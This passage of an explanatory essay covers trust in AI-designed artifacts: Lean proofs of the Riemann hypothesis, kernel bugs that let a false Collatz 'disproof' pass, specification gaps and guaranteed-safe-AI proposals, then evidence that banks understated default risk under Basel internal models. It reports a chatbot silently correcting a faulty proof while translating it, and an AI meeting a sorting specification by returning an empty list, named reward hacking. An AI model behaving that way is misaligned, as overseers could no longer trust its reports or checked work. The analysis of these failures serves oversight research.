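That gap is serious for a mathematician looking for new ideas, but someone who only needs the result can still use it. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if a more general form of the hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers that form too, so a programmer can now rely on Miller's test without reading any of the 17 million lines.

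### Twenty lines that somebody has to read

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about the proof, counts about twenty lines that a person has to read. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis takes up two of them. Those lines state that every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero, except the negative even numbers and *s* = 1, has real part ½.

The first version of the statement left out the exception for *s* = 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give it about −0.977 there. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built that construction, describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). When Loeffler announced the first version, two other mathematicians pointed out the omission. It was harmless because the arbitrary value is not 0. If it had been 0,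 the statement would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with prime numbers. Noticing the omission took people who knew the subject.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much more mixed. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the release reported progress on 372 problems, but the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it.

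None of those three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the manuscripts did. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard examines that code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed it did.

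Some statements are also too long to read quickly. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry. Understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. By contrast, people had reviewed the definitions for the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a badly managed rush to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

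Checking a theorem also doesn't show that the explanation beside it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0. Asked to translate this into Lean, the chatbot used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so. Lean accepted the result, but the written proof was still wrong. The same paper reports mismatches between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the Lean version. An overseer who receives a checked proof with a readable summary should therefore rely on the proof and treat the summary with some suspicion.

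### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is itself a program and can contain bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. A second checker, nanoda, also accepted it because Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. Lean's developers received a report of the kernel bug on 28 July and pushed a fix within an hour.

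Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares the second checker to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, and which breaks down when the first one does. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a kernel. De Moura replies that fooling both checkers took two different bugs. OpenAI then helped search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. This is decent evidence for using several checkers, provided they are up to date.

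False proofs can also exploit flaws in the software around the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean handled text that made a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem appear to pass. Reviewers of the Riemann proof therefore exported the raw steps to a plain file and checked them separately, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

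Lean's developers have since proved a checker correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and the proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The guarantee still requires trust in the consistency of ordinary set theory and in Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof. A compiler bug could also undermine it, and Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language to reduce that risk. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being told to.

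### Programs that come with proofs

Con-leche is an AI-designed artifact that people can trust because of a proof. The idea of sending a program with a proof of its safety is older. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University wanted computers to run code from strangers safely without slowing it down, and their solution became known as *proof-carrying code*.

In this scheme, the computer's owner publishes a safety policy. The policy for a program that filters network traffic might let it read each incoming message but no other part of memory. The filter's author sends the program along with a proof that it complies. The receiving computer works out from the program and the policy what the proof must establish, checks the proof, and then runs the filter at full speed. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still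 obeys the policy.

With proof-carrying code, the party that knows more has to supply evidence that the other can check easily, so a bank's supervisor would like to be in the position of the computer receiving the code. But Necula and Lee's policy covered only safety, so a filter that threw away every message would have passed.

Proving that a whole program does its job used to take a great deal of labor. In 2009 an Australian team did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, after about 20 person-years of work on roughly 8,700 lines of code. AI is quickly reducing the labor needed. In 2025 Zhe Ye and colleagues tested general-purpose models on VERINA, a set of Lean programming tasks, and the best model produced a valid proof on its first try less than 5% of the time. By October 2026 Claude had written con-leche and its proof, though with expert help.

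Proofs are still far less common in ordinary software. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in Lean. Its developer proved a few properties, relied on standard tests for the rest, and concluded that such a site could only "partly" be made correct by construction. One difficulty is deciding what "correct" would mean for a whole website.

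### A sorting program that returns nothing

It is easy to leave a requirement out of a specification, even for a sorting program. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts numbers, with a proof that the list it returns is always in order. The system writes a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification, and Lean would accept the proof.

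The company could add requirements until only a real sorting program satisfies them.

| What the specification requires | A program that meets it | Result for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | returns an empty list | nothing |
| It also has the same length as the input | returns zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also uses only numbers from the input | repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
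| It also contains each number as often as the input does | has to sort the list | 1, 2, 3 |

The last version allows only one correct answer for each list, but it doesn't limit how long a program can take to find it. A program could try every possible arrangement until it found one in order, which for 20 different numbers could take 77 years at a billion arrangements a second.

A single trial run would expose the program that returns nothing. Testing could miss less obvious gaps, and rewarding an AI system for producing checked proofs could lead it to find them. Exploiting such gaps would be a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the measure used to judge it without doing the intended task.

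Requiring a proof would stop the payroll program that starts stealing pence next March only if the specification forbids the theft. If the specification requires the program to pay employees the right amounts on every date and to pay nobody else, no valid proof can exist, even though the program would pass every test on last year's payrolls. But if the specification covers only what employees receive, a program that takes the pence from the company's own account could still have a valid proof.

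### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. It calls for a mathematical model of the part of the world the system affects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets that specification. Where certainty is impossible, the proof could put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

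For the emergency grid program, the world model would include the equations for power flow and the ways lines can fail. The specification might require that no hospital lose power for more than ten seconds. A proof would then cover every combination of failures in the model, whereas a simulation covers only the combinations somebody runs. Nobody would need to understand the AI system that wrote the program.

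Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, not the world. If a heatwave makes power lines sag into trees and the model omits this, the hospital may lose power even though the proof is valid. For many of the dangers people worry about most, such as an AI system helping to design a virus, Dickson thinks no adequate model exists, because it would have to describe human bodies in far more detail than anyone can measure. He also doubted that AI would help with this in time. AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs, which weakens that last doubt, but modeling a human body is a separate problem.

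Supporters can answer part of this by using cautious models. Engineers who don't know exactly how far a power line will sag can require a proof that covers every amount up to a generous limit, and switch to a simpler backup program if sensors show the line sagging past it. That seems workable for a grid, which people built and can measure. It is much less convincing for a virus, or for a specification that forbids "harm" without defining it precisely.

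### Which designs can have a full specification

If a design comes with a checkable proof, people need to understand the specification instead of the design. They have to know what the design is supposed to do well enough to notice if the specification misses a case, such as *s* = 1 or an empty list. This is often much easier than understanding the design itself, but how much easier depends on the design.

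| Artifact | What people can specify and prove | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | the theorem | whether its definitions are the intended ones |
| Sorting program or compiler | the correct result for every input | speed and side effects, unless somebody adds them |
| Wireless chip | its response to signals, within stated tolerances | manufacturing faults and conditions beyond those tolerances |
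| Grid program | limits it must respect in every modelled failure | failures missing from the model |
| Credit model | that it calculates correctly, and that more debt never lowers a borrower's estimated risk | whether borrowers will default as often as it predicts |
| New medicine | little beyond its chemical structure | whether it is safe and works in patients |

Full specifications are most realistic for software whose job is mathematical, such as compilers, encryption and proof checkers. They are harder to write when success depends on physical surroundings, and perhaps impossible when it depends on biology or on what people will do.

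An AI system could write the specification too, but then somebody has to check it. In the VERINA tests, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification only about half the time. An overseer who let the same system write the design, the proof and the specification, and read none of them, would know only that the three were consistent with each other.

Most of what a bank supervisor wants to know cannot be proved. A bank could prove that its software applies the Basel formula correctly to every loan, which would rule out some costly programming errors, but it could not prove that a group of borrowers with an estimated 1% probability of default will default at that rate next year. The bank has the most room to be optimistic when it makes that estimate.

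## Do banks exploit models that supervisors cannot easily check?

A bank that underestimates its borrowers' default risk saves money. Since Basel II, economists have searched loan records for signs that banks take advantage of this. Most found some, although they have better evidence of what banks reported than of why banks reported it.

### What a lower estimate is worth

Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank reports each borrower's average probability of default (PD) in normal times. The regulator's formula converts this PD into the default rate expected in a recession so severe that it should happen only once in a thousand years. The bank needs enough capital to cover the losses of that year, minus those of an average year.

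In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee gives the formula for loans to companies, which is equivalent to this:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × A

- *K* is the required capital, as a share of the amount the borrower owes at default.
- *N* is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given number. *G* is its inverse, which turns a probability back into a number. The 0.999 represents the thousand-year recession.
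- *R* measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the economy as a whole. The regulator sets it at R = 0.12w + 0.24(1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)). It falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest, who more often fail for reasons of their own. Smaller companies get a slightly lower value.
- *A* adjusts for the length of the loan. It equals (1 + (M − 2.5)b) / (1 − 1.5b), where M is the maturity in years and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

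The risk weight is K multiplied by 12.5 (1 divided by 8%). Here is the calculation for a loan of 100 with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, first with a PD of 1% and then with 0.5%.

| | PD 1% | PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the severe recession | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that recession | 6.31 | 4.40 |
| Loss in an average year | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Difference between the two | 5.86 | 4.17 |
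| Maturity adjustment | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Required capital | 7.39 | 5.57 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

Halving the reported PD therefore lowers the risk weight from about 92% to about 70%, which cuts required capital by a quarter. On €10 billion of such loans, the bank would need €182 million less capital. If capital costs 10 percentage points a year more than deposits, the bank saves about €18 million a year without any change in its borrowers.

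Banks gain the most from each step of understating risk on loans that look safe. The risk weights below come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a table that accompanied the Basel II rules.

| True PD | Reported PD | Risk weight falls from | to | Fall per 0.1 points of understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.05% | 29.65% | 19.65% | 20.0 |
| 0.50% | 0.40% | 69.61% | 62.72% | 6.9 |
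| 1.00% | 0.75% | 92.32% | 82.78% | 3.8 |
| 2.00% | 1.50% | 114.86% | 105.59% | 1.9 |
| 5.00% | 4.00% | 149.86% | 139.58% | 1.0 |

This happens because safe borrowers seldom default except in very bad times. For the thousand-year recession, the formula multiplies a PD of 0.1% by about 34, a PD of 1% by 14 and a PD of 10% by 4, so it magnifies errors in small PDs much more than errors in large ones. Errors in small PDs are also harder to catch, because banks and supervisors have few defaults to check them against.

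Banks on the advanced approach estimate LGD themselves, which gives them an even simpler way to reduce their required capital. The requirement is proportional to LGD, so a bank that reports an LGD of 22.5% instead of 45% halves it at any PD.

The Basel Committee chose a confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. That margin works well if some estimates are too high and others too low, but the errors gradually use it up if most estimates are too low.

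### One firm, two banks

More borrowers may default than a bank predicted because the bank was unlucky, so excess defaults alone don't show that it exploited its model. Behn, Haselmann and Vig used the way Germany introduced the IRB approach to make a better comparison.

Because supervisors approved models portfolio by portfolio, a German bank could take up to five years to switch all its loans to internal models. Meanwhile, it had to report PDs for the portfolios still waiting for approval. Those PDs had no effect on its capital requirement, so it had little reason to understate them.

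For example, a machine-tool maker might borrow from two such banks. Bank A has approval for the portfolio that contains its loan to the firm, and Bank B is still waiting. Loan contracts in Germany generally have cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on all. The firm's chance of default is therefore the same for both banks. If Bank A reports 0.75% and Bank B reports 1%, at least one estimate is wrong, and only Bank A gains from a low figure.

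Behn and colleagues made this comparison with the German central bank's credit register, which records loans of €1.5 million or more. They had about 297,000 yearly loan records from 2008 to 2012, including about 51,000 for firms that had both kinds of loan in the same year. For the same firm in the same year, PDs were 22 to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an understatement of that size would raise required capital from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09 for every €100 of unsecured lending.

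The low PDs also turned out to be the inaccurate ones.

| | Average reported PD | Share that defaulted within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loans under approved models | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans still waiting for approval | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Drafts of the paper from 2015 and 2016 put the understatement at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The 2022 version omits that range, but its averages imply a gap of about 0.8 points, which varied from 1.5 in 2008 to 0.3 in 2010.

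The recession can't explain all of this. Since a PD is meant to be a long-run average, it should be too low in bad years and too high in good ones. Germany had both kinds of year between 2008 and 2012, but the PDs from approved models were too low in every year. The PDs for waiting loans were about right in 2008 and somewhat too high afterwards, as one would expect in a recovery.

Banks had to start with the portfolios for which they had the most data, and the approved models were better at telling which borrowers would default, so supervisors did not happen to approve the worst models first. The problem was that the models' estimates were too low overall. A model that gives three firms default probabilities of 0.2%, 0.5% and 2% when the true figures are 0.4%, 1% and 4% ranks the firms correctly but leaves the bank with too little capital.

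### The safest-looking loans

If banks were responding to the formula, they should have understated risk most where doing so reduced their capital requirement most. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported PD and recalculated the capital requirement using actual default rates.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults relative to reported PD | Capital per 100, as reported | Capital per 100, at actual default rates | Extra capital needed (€ billion) |
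|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | about 9 times | 1.9 | 6.1 | 24.4 |
| 0.12 to 0.39% | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.39 to 1.14% | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 | 1.2 |

The total is €34.7 billion, or 76% more than the banks had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. About 70% of that comes from the group that looked safest.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Any group of loans chosen for low risk estimates will include many whose risk the bank underestimated by honest mistake, just as a group of students chosen for high marks will include some who were lucky. Defaults were also higher than average in 2008 and 2009, but the calculation treats those years as normal.

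Both objections apply less to the comparison of loans to the same firm, which shows a similar but weaker pattern. The paper's estimates imply that approved models understated PDs by about 30% for firms of below-median risk and about 12% for riskier firms, relative to other banks' estimates for the same firms.

The understatement was concentrated in new lending. PDs fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the 2007 reform than for loans made in the year before it. By 2010 the difference was about 1 point. Among loans not yet under approved models, there was no clear difference between those made before and after the reform. Banks do not seem to have lowered the PDs of existing customers, which barely changed when a portfolio switched to the new approach.

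A bank could not alter an approved model without permission, but its staff still chose some of its inputs. For example, they might judge a company's management or competitive position, and could leave out something unfavourable without changing the model. Behn and colleagues think this is a likely way for banks to exploit the models. If so, a supervisor who understood every equation could still have missed it, so it is unclear whether the models' complexity or the banks' discretion did more harm.

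### Did the banks know?

The main evidence that banks exploited these models is the interest rates they charged. A bank normally charges a borrower less if it believes the borrower is safe. But banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans under approved models and 7.9% on loans waiting for approval. For loans to the same firm in the same year, the difference was 1 to 2 percentage points. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew of risks they did not report.

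This is the weakest part of the German evidence. The credit register doesn't record interest rates, so the economists worked them out from repayment patterns and firms' total interest bills. The comparison within firms had only 1,677 observations. The result is also slightly odd, because the firm's chance of default was the same for both lenders, and a well-informed firm would presumably prefer the cheaper loan. One loan might cost more because it ran for longer or ranked behind the other in a bankruptcy. Behn and colleagues allowed for each loan's size and collateral, and for how heavily the firm relied on the bank, but these may not capture every difference between the contracts.

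Other evidence supports this. Eventual loss rates were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on portfolios under approved models. In 2013 the European Central Bank examined the books of 25 German banks that accounted for most of the loans in the sample, and made them set aside about €3 billion more for losses on company loans. The increases tended to be larger at banks with more of their lending under the IRB approach, though the correlation was fairly weak.

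Banks with less capital also reported lower PDs. For the same firm in the same year, a bank with a capital ratio of 10% reported a PD roughly 9% lower than a bank with a ratio of 15%. This is consistent with banks close to the legal minimum trying hardest to save capital. In the best-capitalised quarter of the sample, PDs were not too low on average.

The evidence that more freedom made things worse is mixed. Behn and colleagues wrote in the 2015 draft, and again in a footnote to the final version, that their results were much stronger under the advanced approach. The final version's figures support this for risk weights, which were lower under the advanced approach although losses were higher, but not for PDs. The gap between PDs and defaults was larger under the advanced approach in 2008, about the same in 2009, and larger under the foundation approach from 2010 to 2012. One possible reason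 is that banks on the advanced approach could lower LGD instead, which is harder for a supervisor to check. More detailed tests had too few suitable loans to be conclusive.

The capital savings affected which banks lent more and which firms they lent to. Around the time of the reform, banks that adopted the IRB approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. The two groups had grown at similar rates beforehand, although the adopters were generally larger and so differed in many other ways. Within the IRB banks, lending also grew about 8% more in approved portfolios than in others. Lending grew most to firms with low PDs, as regulators had intended, but these were also the firms whose risk the banks understated most.

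### Innocent explanations

Banks may have understated risk unintentionally. If three banks honestly estimate a firm's PD at 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%, the bank with the lowest estimate has the lowest capital requirement, so it can offer the best terms and is likely to win the loan. The register then records 0.8%, although the average estimate was 1.0%. Over thousands of loans, this effect, which economists call the winner's curse, would make the recorded PDs too low even if every bank did its best.

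The winner's curse can explain why new loans had the largest errors, why PDs on existing loans did not change, and why lending grew most to firms that looked safe. Behn and colleagues accept that it may have played a part, but point out that interest rates were higher on these loans, whereas a bank that wins customers with good terms should charge less. That is a reasonable reply, but it depends on the interest rate data, which are the most limited in the study. The winner's curse is less able to explain why banks with less capital gave the same firm a lower PD.

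Rigid rules could also be to blame. Loan officers who overruled a model too often would attract the supervisor's attention, so they may have left outdated PDs alone while adjusting interest rates freely. This would explain why interest rates predicted defaults better than PDs did, but not why the errors went mostly in one direction.

Behn and colleagues provide strong evidence that banks reported lower risk when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold. Their evidence that anyone did this on purpose is weaker, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. Intent matters to an overseer because punishing deliberate misreporting would do little about unintended errors.

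### American banks that share a loan

American data allow a different comparison, between banks that lend to the same company. When a company wants a loan larger than any one bank is willing to risk, several banks form a *syndicate* and each provides part of it. Since 2009 US regulators have collected large banks' risk estimates for their shares of these loans. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used these reports to test whether a bank's estimate depended on its own finances.

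The study covered 14,870 loan facilities to 7,569 borrowers, with estimates from 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013. It measured how far each bank's PD for a loan was above or below the median of the banks' PDs for that loan. Banks with less capital tended to be below the median. The average gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets on a typical loan by a third.

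Some banks may always be more optimistic than others, which could lead them both to estimate low risk and to hold little capital. To test this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. They still found a link between low capital and low risk estimates, which a permanent difference in optimism could not explain.

The link was strongest for large loans, risky borrowers and companies whose shares do not trade publicly. Outsiders know much less about these companies, so a bank can more easily choose an estimate that suits it. In Germany, too, Behn and colleagues found weaker effects for firms rated by an outside agency, though only about one firm in a thousand had such a rating. Banks presumably know that a supervisor can compare their estimates with public ratings.

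Plosser and Santos also examined the interest rates set by the banks that arranged the loans. The reported PD was a fairly good guide to the borrower's rate at banks with plenty of capital, but a poorer one at banks short of capital. This suggests that banks short of capital priced loans using information that they left out of their reports. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same conclusions.

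The design has a serious limit because the median estimate in a syndicate may differ from the loan's true risk. If the banks with more capital were too cautious, those with less might have been right. Plosser and Santos compared banks' reports only with one another, whereas Behn and colleagues could also check reports against defaults. The median also often rested on few reports, since an average of only 2.4 of these banks reported on each loan. Some banks were still in a trial period and did not yet use their estimates to set capital, although they could expect to do so soon.

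The two studies also found the greatest bias in different places, among the safest loans in Germany and among riskier ones in the United States. Plosser and Santos argue that to save a given amount of capital, a bank has to cut a high PD by more than a low one. The units may also account for some of the difference. Understating a PD by 20% means an error of one percentage point if the true figure is 5%, but 0.02 points if it is 0.1%.

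Differences between banks' estimates don't by themselves show that any bank is exploiting the rules. Simon Firestone and Marcelo Rezende found that banks' estimates for identical syndicated loans varied considerably, but their data came from a single point in time, so they could not see whether a bank's estimates changed with its capital. According to Plosser and Santos, other researchers had found similar disagreements in 2000 and 2002. No bank's capital requirement depended on IRB estimates then. Honest lenders disagree because it is difficult to judge whether a company will default.

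### Trading losses, weak supervisors and a new accounting rule

In trading, a bank's risk estimates can be checked against actual results much sooner. A bank that reports a one-day value-at-risk of €10 million at 99% confidence should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng counted how often banks' losses exceeded their reported value-at-risk. When a bank's equity fell, this happened more often in the following quarter, particularly when the financial system was under stress.

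A sudden market fall could produce this pattern even if banks reported honestly, because it would reduce a bank's equity and also cause losses larger than any model predicted. The economists therefore used the Basel rules, under which the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly once a bank has had a certain number of large losses. They found more underreporting where the benefit was larger. This is good evidence that incentives mattered, but it concerns market risk. If a bank reports too low a PD on a mortgage, it may be years before losses test the estimate in a similar way.

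Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche compared 115 banks in 21 OECD countries before and after supervisors approved their internal models. Reported risk per unit of assets fell after approval, and it fell most at banks with little capital and in countries with weak supervision. Some of the fall is not evidence of abuse, because regulators meant the IRB approach to require slightly less capital, and banks that adopt it may also move into safer lending. Neither explanation easily accounts for the larger fall under weak supervision. However, countries with weak supervision differ in other ways, and we can't tell from bank-wide totals what happened to any particular loan.

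Banks' ratings also appear to respond to incentives from outside the capital rules. New accounting standards required some German banks to set aside money earlier for loans that might go bad. The cut-off depended on the bank's own rating of the borrower, so the bank's estimate determined how much a loan would cost it, as it does under the capital rules. *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model* (Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues, 2022) found that banks subject to the new standards gave better ratings to the same borrowers.

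### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

*Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) announced the results of a study by regulators on the Basel Committee, which used data from more than 100 major banks. For the study, 32 large international banks provided their risk estimates for the same sets of governments, banks and companies.

Arnal and Lannoo describe how replacing banks' own estimates with a common benchmark would change a capital ratio of 10%. The ratio would move by no more than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by as much as two points in either direction for the outliers. If two banks have identical loans and capital of 10 each, but one reports a ratio of 12% and the other 8%, the first has calculated risk-weighted assets of 83 and the second 125, which is 50% more for the same borrowers.

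Most of the banks were much closer together than that. They also broadly agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others. As with the German models, they disagreed mainly about how risky the borrowers were in absolute terms.

The banks assessed the same borrowers, so differences between their portfolios could not explain the results. But nobody knew the borrowers' true PDs, and large companies, banks and governments default too rarely for anyone to learn them quickly. National supervisors had also imposed different requirements on their banks, so a high estimate might reflect a strict supervisor rather than a cautious bank. The exercise measured how much the banks' estimates differed, but could not establish whether the low estimates were too low or who was responsible for them.

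A later Basel Committee study found even wider ranges for household and small-business lending. Banks' average risk weights ran from 5% to 80% on mortgages and from 11% to 82% on credit cards and similar lending. These figures are less informative than they look because each bank reported on its own customers. A bank that lends half the value of a house to people with secure jobs should have a much lower risk weight than one that lends nearly the full value to people without secure jobs.

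### Evidence in the models' favour

Most of the variation in risk weights between banks seems to be legitimate. In its 2013 study, the Basel Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the differences in credit risk weights to real differences in how risky banks' assets were, which the IRB approach was meant to reflect. The rest is still large enough to matter, because a bank's capital is a small fraction of its assets.

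Irina Barakova and Ajay Palvia found that American banks' internal risk estimates generally reflected the risk of the loans, so a regulator who replaced the models with fixed weights would lose useful information. However, large American banks did not start using these estimates to set their capital until 2014, and even then a separate minimum limited what they could gain from lower estimates. The study is therefore better evidence of how well banks can estimate risk than of what they report when a lower figure saves them money.

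Doriana Cucinelli and colleagues (2018) examined 177 western European banks from 2008 to 2015. As economies weakened, credit risk rose less at banks using the IRB approach than at banks using the standardised one. The researchers think the IRB approach encouraged banks to manage risk better, one of the reasons regulators gave for adopting it. Better-managed banks may also have been more likely to apply, since approval required years of data and a working risk department. Either way, a bank can choose its borrowers more carefully and still report too low a PD for them.

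These findings are compatible with the German ones. A bank needs to rank borrowers accurately to decide whom to lend to and what to charge. It has less reason to get the overall level of PDs right in its reports to the supervisor, because uniformly low PDs reduce the capital it must hold without changing the ranking.

Much of the evidence is also old. The German loan records end in 2012 and the American ones in 2013, before the output floor and the European Central Bank's large review of internal models. When Arnal and Lannoo defended the floor in 2026, they used the results of that review but still relied on the Basel Committee's earlier comparisons for the size of the differences between banks. Current models may be better, but the formula still rewards low estimates, at least for banks that the floor does not yet affect.

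### Why supervisors missed it

German supervisors had approved these models after on-site examinations, so it is surprising that the understatement lasted five years. Behn and colleagues suggest several ordinary reasons. Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and examined them one at a time, with far fewer defaults to go on than the economists, who pooled nearly 240,000 records from approved models. Cutting an existing customer's PD just after approval would also have looked suspicious, but a new customer had no earlier PD from that bank for comparison.

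Supervisors also did not see the interest rates on individual loans, which would have been some of the most useful information. With those rates, they could easily have asked why a bank was charging a supposedly safe company so much, even without understanding the bank's model.

A less charitable possibility is that supervisors were reluctant to challenge large domestic banks. Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but don't demonstrate it. Some evidence for it comes from the period after 2014, when the European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found that banks under the new supervisor had to hold more capital against loans to the same firm than banks that stayed under local supervision, and that local supervisors had treated larger banks more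 leniently. Since the firms were the same, the amount of capital behind a loan depended partly on who supervised the bank. The banks' estimates didn't necessarily become more accurate, though, because the new supervisor might simply have been stricter with everyone.

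## Can tests of results catch a bad design in time?

Supervisors had approved the German banks' models before defaults exposed the models' flaws. Anyone who approves an AI-designed product based on its results may face a similar delay, so it matters how often tests expose a bad design and how long they take.

### Counting a trading model's bad days

In 1996 bank regulators wrote a test of trading models based almost entirely on results. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares each day's trading result with its value-at-risk at 99% confidence. A day when the loss exceeds the value-at-risk is an *exception*. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the past 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should have two or three.

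A bank's capital requirement was normally three times its model's estimate of the loss over ten days, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions. The last four columns of the table below give the chance of each result for an accurate model and for models that have exceptions two, three and five times as often as they should.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate | Twice | Three times | Five times |
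|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 to 9 | yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| 10 or more | red | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

The test catches very bad models reliably but often misses moderately bad ones. A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions falls in the green zone about 44% of the time. If trading results follow a bell curve, that model's estimates are about 12% too low.

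The Committee knew about this weakness. It found that any single cut-off would reject too many good models or accept too many bad ones, so it added the yellow zone. In that zone, the multiplier generally rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the multiplier rises almost automatically, and the bank has to start improving the model immediately.

The penalties make up for some of what the test misses. Suppose a bank deliberately lowers its estimates by 12%, and supervisors apply every increase in the table. Its multiplier will average about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank with the same trades. Its capital requirement will then be about 4% lower than the honest bank's, instead of 12% lower. The penalties can therefore remove about two-thirds of the reward for lowering the estimates, even though the test misses the fault nearly half the time.

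When the result is unclear, the supervisor still has to examine the model itself. The Basle Committee wanted banks to explain every exception. An exception might happen because an overseas office reported its positions incorrectly, because a computer divided by 250 instead of 225, or because of bad luck. The number of exceptions doesn't show which of these happened, and a loss slightly above the estimate counts the same as one ten times larger.

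### Why loans are harder to test

A credit model's predictions cover a whole year, and most borrowers will not default whether the model is right or wrong.

Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.5% for 400 loans, which implies an average of two defaults a year, but the true PD is 1%, which implies four. A supervisor who looks only at the number of defaults wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate model. If the reported PD were accurate and the loans defaulted independently, there would be five or more defaults in 5.2% of years, slightly above the supervisor's limit, and six or more in 1.6%. The supervisor therefore rejects the model only if there are at least six defaults. With a true PD of 1%, that happens in only about 21% of years, so a bank that reports half the true PD has nearly a four-in-five chance of passing.

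The test is much more reliable with more loans. With 2,000 loans, the supervisor would need 16 defaults and would detect the same understatement about 84% of the time. A bank with 400 loans would take five years to provide as much evidence, and during that time its capital requirement would be too low.

Even this is too optimistic, because loans don't default independently. Suppose the PD is 0.25% in four years out of five and 1.5% in the fifth, a recession year, so that it still averages 0.5%. A bank with an accurate model and 400 loans would then have six or more defaults in over half of recession years. To avoid rejecting too many accurate models, the supervisor would have to raise the threshold to nine.

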